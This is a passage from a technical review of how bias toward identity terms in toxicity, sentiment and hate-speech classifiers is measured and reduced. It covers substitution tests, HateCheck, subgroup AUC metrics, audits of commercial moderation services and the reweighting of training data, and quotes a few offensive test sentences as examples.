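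A dataset's gap is the average gap over all its texts that contain an identity term. Garg and colleagues used 35 terms and found a gap of 0.140 on harmless comments from an internet forum. They measured only comments of at most ten tokens, because a swap in a longer text more often produces nonsense. Swapping one word can fail even in a short sentence. "Christians go to church" would also need "church" changed to become a natural sentence about Jews.

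A classifier can have a low gap and still be poor. One that gives every text a score of 0.5 has a gap of zero. A classifier with no gap can also make more errors on real comments about one group, since people write different things about different groups. Checking other measures is even more important because developers can train a model specifically to shrink the gap.

### Pairs that deserve different scores

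The test's assumption that both versions of a sentence deserve the same score fails for asymmetric pairs, which differ only in an identity term but deserve different labels. An example is the insult "That's so gay" and the harmless "That's so straight."

If a developer requires equal scores for this pair, the classifier will get one of the sentences wrong. It will either score both high and flag a harmless remark about straight people, or score both low and let through an insult against gay people. The same problem arises with stereotypes about one group that make no sense when applied to another.

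Garg and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a version of their model to have almost no gap. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these, about a third, had an asymmetric counterpart, meaning that the identity term mattered to the correct label. In 20 other cases the new model was right where the original had been wrong, and none of those was asymmetric.

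Their partial solution is to measure the gap separately on harmless and toxic comments, and to rely mainly on the harmless ones. A harmless comment about one group usually stays harmless when the group changes. If a comment is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, most swaps make it harmless, so the scores should differ. They point out exceptions, such as a harmless mention of "black power", which changes meaning when "black" is replaced with "white". In sentiment analysis, the labels don't separate the asymmetric pairs as clearly.

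Reporting results for toxic and non-toxic text separately is useful even when a dataset has few asymmetric pairs, because a single average could hide changes in opposite directions. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) measured the gap for models trained with swapped examples and found that it shrank on non-toxic text but grew on toxic text.

In some fields a tester can remove asymmetric pairs by hand. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that rank emergency patients by urgency, changes the patient's gender and keeps the medical details the same. It does not swap the gender in 22 cases, such as those involving pregnancy or prostate complaints, because the result would be medically implausible. Online insults are harder to sort this way because whether a phrase is an insult depends on the audience.

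### How much the result depends on the template

Templates give a tester control, but few people write sentences like "The conversation with my aunt was vexing". The result may also depend on a template's exact wording. To find out how much, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote templates from earlier studies and repeated the tests. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, added an exclamation mark or used a synonym, and had a small group of experts vote on whether each new version was close enough to the original.

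They trained a sentiment classifier and tested it on seven emotional templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 40 rewordings of them. For 13 of the 40, the verdict on gender bias differed from the verdict on the original template. Nine went from a significant bias towards men to no significant bias, three went the opposite way, and one switched from favouring men to favouring women. (Favouring here means a higher probability of positive sentiment.)

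This result is less damaging to substitution tests than it sounds, because a p-value can cross 0.05 after a slight change in the scores. "Significant" and "not significant" may therefore describe nearly equal biases, and only one rewording reversed the direction of the bias. But a tester who chose different wordings could have reported a much weaker bias, and most published tests use very few templates.

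Rewording also changed the toxicity results a lot. Seshadri and colleagues added up the differences between each identity term's error rate and the overall error rate. The sum fell from 7.69 to 5.78 for false positives and rose from 1.22 to 2.77 for false negatives. A developer who used these sums to choose between two models could pick a different one depending on the phrasing.

One way to test with many more sentences is to have a language model write them. *BTC-SAM* (2025) describes prompting a model for sentences that connect a social group with a particular concept, then prompting it to rewrite each sentence for another group. The rewriting step can change pronouns throughout a sentence, which a simple word swap can't. But generated sentences may lack the richness and unpredictability of ordinary writing, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Datasets for Fairness in Language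 Models*. Real comments have that variety, but they also contain their writers' biases, which makes it harder to tell whether a biased result comes from the model or the text.

### What a name stands for

Swapping first names can test for racial bias in the many sentences that name a person without mentioning race. But a first name can also suggest social class or age. If a classifier scores a sentence lower with "Latoya" than with "Amanda", the test alone can't show whether it is reacting to race, class or both.

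Swapping one name for another may change a classifier's score partly for reasons unrelated to the person named. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, point out that a name's demographic associations are correlated with how common it is in text and with how many tokens a program splits it into. When they tested language models on questions about social situations, controlling for each factor in turn, both demographic associations and the number of tokens affected the models' behaviour. A rare name split into three tokens may therefore get a different score from a common name kept as one token, even if both names suggest the same race and gender.

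Name lists also often don't work outside the place, period or kind of text they were made for, according to *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021). Eleven of the papers it reviewed used name lists from a few earlier studies, and none of the data in those papers recorded how people identify their own race.

A partial remedy is to measure how much the score changes when the name changes but the group does not. *EQUITRIAGE* includes such a swap, from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", and another that keeps the name and changes only the stated gender and pronouns. If swaps within a group move the scores as much as swaps between groups, the scores are sensitive to names, and there is little reason to call that racial bias.

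### HateCheck and tests with known answers

A plain substitution test checks only whether a classifier's scores agree when the identity word changes. A classifier passes if it wrongly flags "I live with two Muslims" and gives the same score to that sentence about every other group. Catching this error requires correct labels for the test sentences.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a widely used set of labelled sentences for testing systems that detect hate speech, which it defines as abuse that targets people for belonging to a protected group. Its 29 tests are based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs or deliberate misspellings, and eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" or a comment that quotes an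 insult to condemn it.

Röttger and colleagues made most of the sentences by filling templates with terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators judged each sentence. When fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and all others from the same template to keep the groups balanced. This left 3,728 sentences.

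Two versions of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, were tested after each was fine-tuned on a different set of tweets. One classified 34.9% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each of the other groups. The other did worst on the sentences about disabled people, with 37.1% correct. Since both had the same architecture, the difference between them suggests that the bias came from the training data.

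Two commercial systems treated the groups almost equally, but neither did well. Jigsaw's Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group, though only 3.8% of the time on sentences such as "No [identity] deserves to die". It made this error for all the groups, so swapping identity words alone would not have exposed it. A product called SiftNinja was about 25% accurate for each group because it labeled nearly everything as acceptable.

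Röttger and colleagues warn that good results show only that a classifier lacks particular weaknesses. The test sentences are short and in English, and they don't cover people who belong to two of the groups, such as Black women. The set also can't be translated directly. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs (slurs that a group uses for itself) and slurs with an innocent second meaning, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

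### Large language models as classifiers

Large language models can now classify text without being trained for the task, but substitution tests of them give less uniform results than the 2018 competition did. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) reports results for several small open models on the Equity Evaluation Corpus. All of them gave marginally higher emotion scores to sentences about women. The models differed on race. One gave higher scores to European-American names, another gave higher scores to African-American names, and the direction for a third depended on the emotion.

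*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on male and female versions of 1,000 short descriptions of people in photographs, asking them to choose from 26 emotions. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA showed no significant gender difference for any emotion. GPT-4o mini and Mistral each showed a significant difference for one emotion, and LLaMA did for two.

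Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models they tested are biased, but their evidence is weak. With 26 emotions and six models, chance would produce about eight significant results at the 0.05 level, and they found four. None would remain significant after the kind of correction that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used. But they compared only the total number of times a model chose each emotion. If a swap removed "happiness" from one description and added it to another, the totals would stay the same, so gender may affect the models' choices more often than the study could detect.

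They also tried to reduce the differences by changing Mistral's instructions. Telling it to disregard any gender bias did not clearly help. Giving it an example in which a man and a woman receive the same emotions made the differences worse, and they were significant for five emotions.

In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify 50 chat messages as positive, negative or neutral, and then added or changed a demographic detail. The models passed 84% to 90% of these tests, depending on the model and the number of examples in the prompt. In one failed test, "The traffic is heavy" was classified as negative but "She thinks the traffic is heavy" as neutral. In another, "The traffic is light" went from positive to neutral when the message attributed the opinion to "a female".

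Racharak and colleagues see possible gender stereotyping here. However, the new sentence reports an opinion, which could make it more neutral regardless of who holds it. They don't give the result for "He thinks the traffic is heavy". The models also failed about as often after harmless changes such as a synonym or a typing error. A better test would compare "she thinks" with "he thinks" and check whether the answers differ more than they do after a typing error.

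*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models from Chinese developers in September 2026. It used the 421 templates from HateCheck, a hate speech test set, that have a version for each of its seven groups. All four models scored at least 95% on HateCheck overall, with accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences counted equally. Still, changing only the group named in the sentence changed the model's verdict in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

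Hy4 and DeepSeek missed hateful sentences about women more often than those about other groups. Hy4's false negative rate for sentences about women was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average for the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Hy4 did not classify "I really can't stand women like you" as hate speech, and its explanation was that the sentence expressed personal dislike of an individual. When "trans people" replaced "women", it classified the sentence as an attack on a group. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the sentence about women but caught it for another group. These explanations match the pattern of errors, though they may not reflect how the model reached its answers.

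Some of these pairs may not be equivalent. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a threat against "that woman" is less obviously hate speech. This can't explain every miss, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women shrank to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 began to miss more hateful sentences about immigrants. Its output sometimes gave that omission as the reason. Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

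Among harmless sentences, by contrast, GLM flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Bias against the identity term seems to explain only part of this gap, because 8 of the 13 sentences about Black people that GLM wrongly flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared only identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

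## Measuring error gaps between groups on real text

A developer needs real texts with reliable labels to measure how many harmless comments about Muslims a site would wrongly delete, because a substitution test can't measure this. The developer sorts the texts by the group they mention and compares the classifier's error rates across groups.

### Equality difference

Suppose a toxicity classifier with a fixed threshold gives these results on 1,200 invented comments:

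| Comments about | Harmless | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Toxic | Missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 500 | 20 | 4% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Muslims | 300 | 60 | 20% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Jews | 200 | 20 | 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 200 | 35 | 17.5% |

Dixon and colleagues summarise such a table in two numbers. FPR and FNR are the overall false positive and false negative rates, and FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates for group t:

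false positive equality difference = sum over groups of |FPR − FPRₜ|

false negative equality difference = sum over groups of |FNR − FNRₜ|

In the example, the false positive equality difference is 6 + 10 + 0 = 16 percentage points, or 0.16. The false negative equality difference is 12.5 + 7.5 + 2.5 = 22.5 points, or 0.225. Both would be zero if every group had the same error rates, an ideal fairness researchers call equality of odds.

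The classifier in the table is strictest with comments about Muslims. It flags more of the harmless ones and misses fewer of the toxic ones. The two sums don't show this, so a developer should publish the rates as well. The sums also grow with the number of groups, which makes a total for 50 identity terms look much worse than a total for three.

Equality differences also depend on the mix of comments. With ten times as many harmless comments about Christians and the same 4% error rate, the overall false positive rate would fall to 5.1%. The false positive equality difference would rise to about 21 points, even though the classifier's error rate for each group would be unchanged.

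### Pinned AUC and its flaw

Error rates also change with the threshold, so Dixon and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't need one. They used simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short" to show that calculating the AUC separately for each group doesn't work. In their simulation, all comments with "short" got higher scores, toxic or not. The AUC was still 0.93 within each group, because toxic comments with "short" still scored above most harmless ones with "short". The AUC for all the comments together was only 0.79, but you can't tell from that number which group has the problem.

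Their solution was the pinned AUC. To calculate it for one group, a developer mixes comments about that group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset and takes the AUC of the mixture. The pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words.

The same researchers soon found a flaw in pinned AUC, which they described in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They tested an early version of Perspective's toxicity classifier on template sentences, half of them toxic for every identity term. When they deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay", the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the classifier had become less biased, even though they hadn't changed it.

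This happens because an AUC is computed over pairs of one toxic and one harmless text. The bias against "gay" shows up mainly in pairs where the harmless text contains "gay" and the toxic one comes from the general sample. These make up 25% of all pairs in a balanced mixture but about 17% after the deletion, so the bias lowers the AUC less. Real datasets almost always have this kind of imbalance.

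### Subgroup and cross-group AUC

In *Nuanced Metrics*, Borkan and colleagues treat the different kinds of pair separately. They use "background" to mean all texts that don't mention the group.

| Measure | Toxic texts | Harmless texts | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless texts about the group |
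| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Background | About the group | Harmless texts about the group score too high, which leads to false positives |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | About the group | Background | Toxic texts about the group score too low, which leads to false negatives |

For example, a classifier might score two toxic background comments 0.9 and 0.7, and two harmless ones 0.2 and 0.1. Among comments about the group, it might score two toxic ones 0.95 and 0.85, and two harmless ones 0.8 and 0.6. The subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1. But the harmless comment about the group at 0.8 scores higher than the toxic background comment at 0.7, so the BPSN AUC is 3/4 and no single threshold can classify all eight comments correctly.

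The early Perspective classifier had the same problem on the template sentences. Its subgroup AUC for "gay" was 0.98 and its BNSP AUC was 1.0, but its BPSN AUC was 0.57. Its BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A harmless sentence with that word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it.

Later work often averages each measure over all identity terms, as *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) does. Averaging makes models easier to compare, but it can hide a model's poor treatment of one group.

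### The Civil Comments data

To try the measures on real text, Borkan and colleagues released about 1.8 million comments from online forums, a dataset now known as Civil Comments. Crowd workers rated every comment for toxicity, and for 450,000 of them they also answered questions such as which genders or religions the comment refers to. Human readers can recognise references to a group that a word list would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god".

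The share of toxic comments varied a lot between groups, and this imbalance distorts pinned AUC. The share was 8% overall, 14% for comments that mention women, 15% for men, 21% for transgender people and 28% for gay people. It was also 23% for heterosexual people, so a high share does not always mean that people are attacking the group named.

The classifier showed more bias on these comments than on the templates. Its AUCs were lower and varied more between groups, though mostly the same groups had the worst results. Harmless comments about Black, gay and Jewish people were especially likely to score too high. The bias was stronger in comments under 100 characters, where the early classifier gave toxic and harmless comments about gay people almost the same range of scores.

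### Predicting occupations from biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected biographies that allow the same comparison for a task closer to hiring. They searched a large public crawl of the web for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and one of 28 occupations. They then trained a classifier to predict the occupation from the rest of each biography, using 65% of the biographies for training and 25%, about 99,000, for testing. People usually write biographies in the third person, so the pronouns reveal the person's gender, at least as male or female.

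They measured the gender gap for each occupation:

gap = share of women in the occupation recognised − share of men in the occupation recognised

For surgeons, the word-based classifier had a gap of −16.5 percentage points. The researchers tested two other classifiers, and the gap was again closely correlated with the share of women in the occupation, at 0.86 for one based on averaged word embeddings and 0.82 for a neural network.

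They also ran a substitution test, removing first names and swapping male and female pronouns and titles. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-based classifier, 12.2% with averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. The word-based classifier labelled some female rappers as models before the swap and as rappers after it.

### When the two kinds of test disagree

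A classifier can pass a substitution test perfectly and still have large gaps between groups. For example, swapping "she" for "he" can't change the predictions of the biography classifiers that work without names and pronouns, yet large gaps remained in some occupations.

The remaining gaps must come from other differences between the biographies. A more thorough swap would include clues such as "husband", but men and women may also describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of an occupation. If female surgeons more often have specialties that the classifier confuses with other medical jobs, swapping words would not reveal the problem, but a recruiter who relied on the classifier would still miss a larger share of the female surgeons than of the male ones.

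The two tests also disagreed in *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services. Google's service had a pinned AUC of only 0.42 to 0.57 for texts about Muslims, depending on the dataset. (The auditors had balanced toxic and harmless texts within each group, which avoids the flaw in this measure.) These low scores led them to expect a large bias when they exchanged words such as "Muslim" for "Christian", but they didn't find one. They suspect that other words in the texts caused the errors. Google's service also flagged a great many harmless texts of all kinds, so part of its poor result may have little to do with Muslims.

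Amazon's service showed the opposite pattern. Its pinned AUC on Civil Comments was 0.89 for Muslims and 0.91 for Jews, but it had the strongest bias against both groups in the substitution test.

This can happen when a word raises scores, but not by enough to put harmless texts above toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues measure such shifts with the average equality gap. For harmless texts, it is the chance that one about the group outscores one from the background, minus one half. On the template sentences, the early Perspective classifier had a nearly perfect BPSN AUC of 0.99 for "queer". But the average equality gap was 0.28, so a harmless sentence with "queer" outscored other harmless sentences 78% of the time. All the terms appear in the same templates, so the word itself must be the cause.

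Hartmann and colleagues point out that comparing error rates, unlike a substitution test, assumes that the labels are right and that texts about every group are equally hard to classify. Raters who mislabel harmless comments about a group can make a good classifier look biased or a biased one look good. But a substitution test covers only the words the tester thought to swap, so it makes sense to run both.

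### Finding test sentences inside a dataset

Most datasets have no labels for the groups mentioned, and paying people to add them is expensive. In *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, Sobhani and Delany (2024) describe two ways to find texts about men and women automatically. Identity Term Sampling counts male words such as "he" and "uncle" and female words such as "she" and "aunt", then assigns the text to the gender with more words, leaving out ties. Identity Term Pattern Extraction searches each sentence for nine grammatical patterns in a fixed order, starting with the subject, so a sentence about a female CEO whom some men criticise counts as being about a woman.

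Sobhani and Delany checked both methods on six datasets with known genders. On the biographies, the grammatical method assigned a gender to 96% of the texts and was right for 99.6% of those. On Civil Comments it was right for only 82%, while the simple count was right for 89%. Neither method recognises names. In conversations about Wikipedia biographies, which use many names, the grammatical method assigned a gender to only half of the texts.

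They then fine-tuned BERT on three hate-speech datasets and used the grammatical method to find test posts about men and women. The table shows how much higher each rate was for posts about women, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Offensive posts correctly flagged | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | +9.3 | +8.6 |
| Davidson and colleagues' tweets | +2.0 | +8.3 |
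| Social Bias Inference Corpus | +3.3 | +10.9 |

In all three datasets, the classifier was more likely to flag posts about women, whether or not the posts were offensive. The gaps were smaller for fake news (at most 4.7 points) and sentiment (under 1 point).

The classifiers were less accurate on template sentences than on the real test posts, at 69% against 83% for Waseem and Hovy's tweets and 73% against 93% for Davidson's. Sobhani and Delany conclude that the templates don't reflect what people actually post. But real posts about men and women differ in more than gender. Most of the offensive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data are sexist, so the classifier had many more examples of sexist abuse to learn from. This could explain part of the 9.3-point gap.

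### Small groups

An error rate based on few texts is unreliable. If a classifier wrongly flags a share p of n harmless texts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In *Lost in Moderation*, the Civil Comments sample contained 6,170 comments about women and 130 about Latino people, with half of each group's comments harmless. If a service flagged 10% of the harmless comments in both groups, the true rate would probably be between 9% and 11% for women, but anywhere from 3% to 17% for Latino people. A gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

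Equality difference makes this worse because it sums absolute values, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. If a classifier had the same 10% false positive rate for all 20 groups, and each group had 65 harmless texts, each measured rate would be off by about 3 points on average, and the equality difference would be about 0.6 purely by chance.

Combining small groups gives more texts but can hide a bias. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity words, sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences about the majority group. For the broader LGBTQ+ label, the difference was only 0.05. For disabled people, they had just 31 suitable sentences, too few to support a conclusion, so they drew none.

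### Audits of commercial services

Researchers often don't report whether a hate-speech classifier works equally well for different groups. Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025 and found that only 20 (35.7%) fully reported a fairness or bias analysis, while 44.6% reported computing costs. According to Matteo Vergani's summary, *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026), studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to include a fairness evaluation.

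The public depends largely on outside audits to learn about error gaps in commercial services. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The table gives error rates on two of their four datasets. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and implied abuse.

| Service | False positives, Civil Comments | False negatives, Civil Comments | False positives, Social Bias corpus | False negatives, Social Bias corpus |
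|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

Every service missed a larger share of implicit abuse than of explicit abuse. Perspective had an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, which comes from Perspective's maker, Jigsaw, but 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. A company's results on its own data may therefore be a poor guide to how its product will perform elsewhere.

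Google's service again had the worst result for a single group. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written sentences about minorities, it labelled 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic, although half were harmless. A higher threshold might have helped, and Google lets its customers set the threshold. Two of the auditors read a sample of the errors. Neutral sentences that only mention a group made up from 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of the false positives they read.

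These results are more than two years old, and companies can change a service without telling anyone. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, roughly halving the number of toxic ones. A gap between groups measured before such an update may since have disappeared or grown. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the old audits. Researchers can still analyse the saved scores for 5.9 million texts that come with *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

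Many platforms are replacing such services with language models whose instructions include the moderation policy. An audit of one model doesn't necessarily apply to another, because language models often classify the same content differently, as *xList-Hate* (2026) notes.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how such systems handle reclaimed slurs. They used 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. They compared four moderation systems, including OpenAI's and Meta's, with four general-purpose language models and Perspective. None reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. The systems built for moderation had no clear advantage.

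With only 100 posts per slur, small differences between systems mean little. The general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-4o, are no longer current. The task is also unusually hard because the annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually can't know. When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions.

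## Rebalancing the training set by adding, removing and weighting examples

A classifier can learn to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse if most of the training comments containing that word were abusive. To rebalance the data, a developer can add harmless comments containing the word, delete toxic ones, or give some comments more weight during training.

### The Wikipedia experiment

Dixon and colleagues added harmless text to the training set of their Wikipedia toxicity classifier. Harmless comments with the affected terms were too rare to collect cheaply, so they took passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic. When they had 1,000 passages labelled as a check, 99.5% were harmless.

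"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" added non-toxic passages containing the terms most skewed toward toxic comments, enough to bring each term's toxic share down to that of the whole dataset. It did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. If it had added only long passages, short comments with "gay" would have stayed mostly toxic. The additions totaled 4,620 passages, a 3.6% increase on the original 127,820 comments.

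They compared this version with the original and with a control to which they had added 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. Since results vary between training runs, they trained each version ten times. They used the equality differences described earlier to measure bias on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic.

| Training set | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
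|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| Random control | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| Rebalanced | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

The control shows that adding more data, or more encyclopedia prose, was not enough by itself to reduce the bias. But the random passages weren't matched for length, so the control doesn't separate the effect of the identity terms from the effect of length.

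Rebalancing cut the false positive equality difference by 29%, so most of the bias remained. The original figures are probably totals over the ten training runs, since a sum of 50 differences between rates, each at most 1, can't reach 74. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) gives the same results as 7.413 and 5.294, one tenth as large. If so, the false positive rate for an average term was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before rebalancing and about 11 points away after it.

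The false negative equality difference also fell, by 16%, even though adding only harmless examples could have made the classifier miss more attacks on the affected groups than on others. But all of this evidence about bias comes from template sentences filled only with terms from the researchers' own list.

### How many examples one word needs

About 640 of the training comments contain "gay", and about 368 of those are toxic. For 368 to be only 9.6% of the comments with the word, there would have to be about 3,830 such comments, so a developer would need to add about 3,200 harmless ones. The general formula, where N is the size of the training set, is

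extra harmless examples = N × [P(word | toxic) − P(word)]

For "gay" this gives 127,820 × (0.03 − 0.005) ≈ 3,200. The overall toxic share cancels out, so the developer doesn't need to know it.

This estimate is calculated from the published word frequencies, which are rounded, and does not appear in the paper. It also ignores length matching. Zhang and colleagues found 868 comments containing "gay" in the full dataset of 159,686, of which 57.4% were toxic. Their counts imply about 3,500 extra examples for the training portion, which is reasonably close to the estimate.

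The same formula gives a total of about 4,900 examples for the nine over-represented terms in the published table, close to the 4,620 passages the researchers added. About two thirds of the 4,900 would be for "gay".

### Deleting, copying and generating examples

A developer who can't find thousands of new harmless comments can reach the same balance in other ways. The table shows what each would require for "gay", again ignoring length.

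| Method | What it would take for "gay" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adding new text | About 3,200 harmless examples | The new text may differ in style from real comments |
| Undersampling (deleting examples) | Deleting about 340 of the 368 toxic comments | Few examples of real abuse remain |
| Oversampling (repeating examples) | Using each of the 271 harmless comments about 12.8 times | The model may memorise the repeated comments |
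| Instance weighting | Multiplying the loss by 2.13 for harmless comments and 0.17 for toxic ones | The weights add no new contexts |

Undersampling suits large datasets in which even the smallest group has thousands of examples. For "gay", it would delete only 0.3% of the training set, but it would leave the classifier just 29 toxic comments from which to learn how people use the word abusively. Oversampling and weighting keep all the data and make sense when the existing harmless examples are varied enough. If none of the 271 harmless comments resembles "I am a gay man", repeating them may not help much with that sentence.

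Generated text can supply new contexts for identity terms. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, wrote templates, filled them with identity terms and used a neural network to paraphrase the results. They combined these sentences with real forum comments and used over- and undersampling to get 50,000 examples in each of four categories: toxic or harmless, with or without a mention of an identity.

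The AUC of Reichert and colleagues' best model rose from 0.76 to 0.82, but the model also flagged many more harmless comments. Its false positive rate rose from 3% to 11% for comments that mention an identity and from 1% to 6% for the rest. Reichert and colleagues consider this a reduction in bias, because the first rate is now about twice the second instead of three times. However, the difference between the rates grew from 2 to 5 percentage points, so bias measured as an equality difference got worse. The likely cause is that half of the new training set was toxic, compared with about 8% of the original comments. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the toxic share of comments containing each term to the overall toxic share instead of to 50%.

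### Instance weighting

Zhang and colleagues worked out weights that remove the connection between identity terms and labels without adding or deleting anything. If y is a comment's label and z is its identity information, the weight is

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

P(y | z) is the share of comments with identity information z that have label y. Q(y) is the share that should have label y, which the researchers set to the label's share in the whole dataset.

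A toxic comment containing "gay" therefore gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.576, or 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904 / 0.424, or 2.13. During training, the program multiplies each comment's loss by its weight. The 368 toxic comments now count as about 61 and the 271 harmless ones as about 578, so the weighted toxic share is 9.6%. The weighted total is still 639, so comments containing "gay" have as much influence on training overall as before.

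A comment may contain several identity terms, and the researchers also wanted to account for its length. They trained a separate simple classifier to predict the label from only the identity terms and the length, and used its predictions as P(y | z). To keep it from memorising labels, they split the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others.

The method assumes that the dataset is a distorted sample from an ideal world in which identity terms are unrelated to toxicity. Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights recover this ideal world if the distortion depends only on the label and the identity information. This is a strong assumption because it requires, for instance, that the harmless comments with "gay" in the dataset are typical of all harmless comments with "gay".

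The table compares weighting with added text on two datasets. For Civil Comments, the added text was 15,249 comments from the Wikipedia data.

| Dataset and method | AUC on ordinary comments | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, original | 0.960 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| Wikipedia, added text | 0.959 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
| Wikipedia, weighting | 0.956 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
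| Civil Comments, original | 0.928 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
| Civil Comments, added text | 0.928 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| Civil Comments, weighting | 0.922 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

Weighting did at least as well as adding text but slightly lowered AUC. The near-zero false positive figures for Civil Comments are less impressive than they look, because the weighted classifier flagged only 0.1% of all harmless template sentences, which left almost no room for differences between groups. The false negative figures left more room for such differences, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

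### Choosing what to balance

A training set can be balanced in several ways, and the choice matters a great deal. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compared three targets on the occupation biographies. The first gives men and women equal weight overall, and the second does so within each occupation. The third gives equal weight to every combination of gender and occupation, so female surgeons count as much as male professors.

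For the second target, the weight of a biography is the number of people in the subject's occupation divided by twice the number of those people who share the subject's gender. If 14.6% of surgeons are women, each female surgeon's biography gets a weight of 3.4 and each male surgeon's gets 0.59.

The gender gap in the table, in percentage points, is the root mean square (a kind of average) of the differences in recognition between men and women across the 28 occupations.

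| What they balanced | Method | Biographies used | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Gender overall | Weighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Gender overall | Deleting | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Gender within occupations | Weighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Gender within occupations | Deleting | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Every combination | Weighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
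| Every combination | Deleting | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

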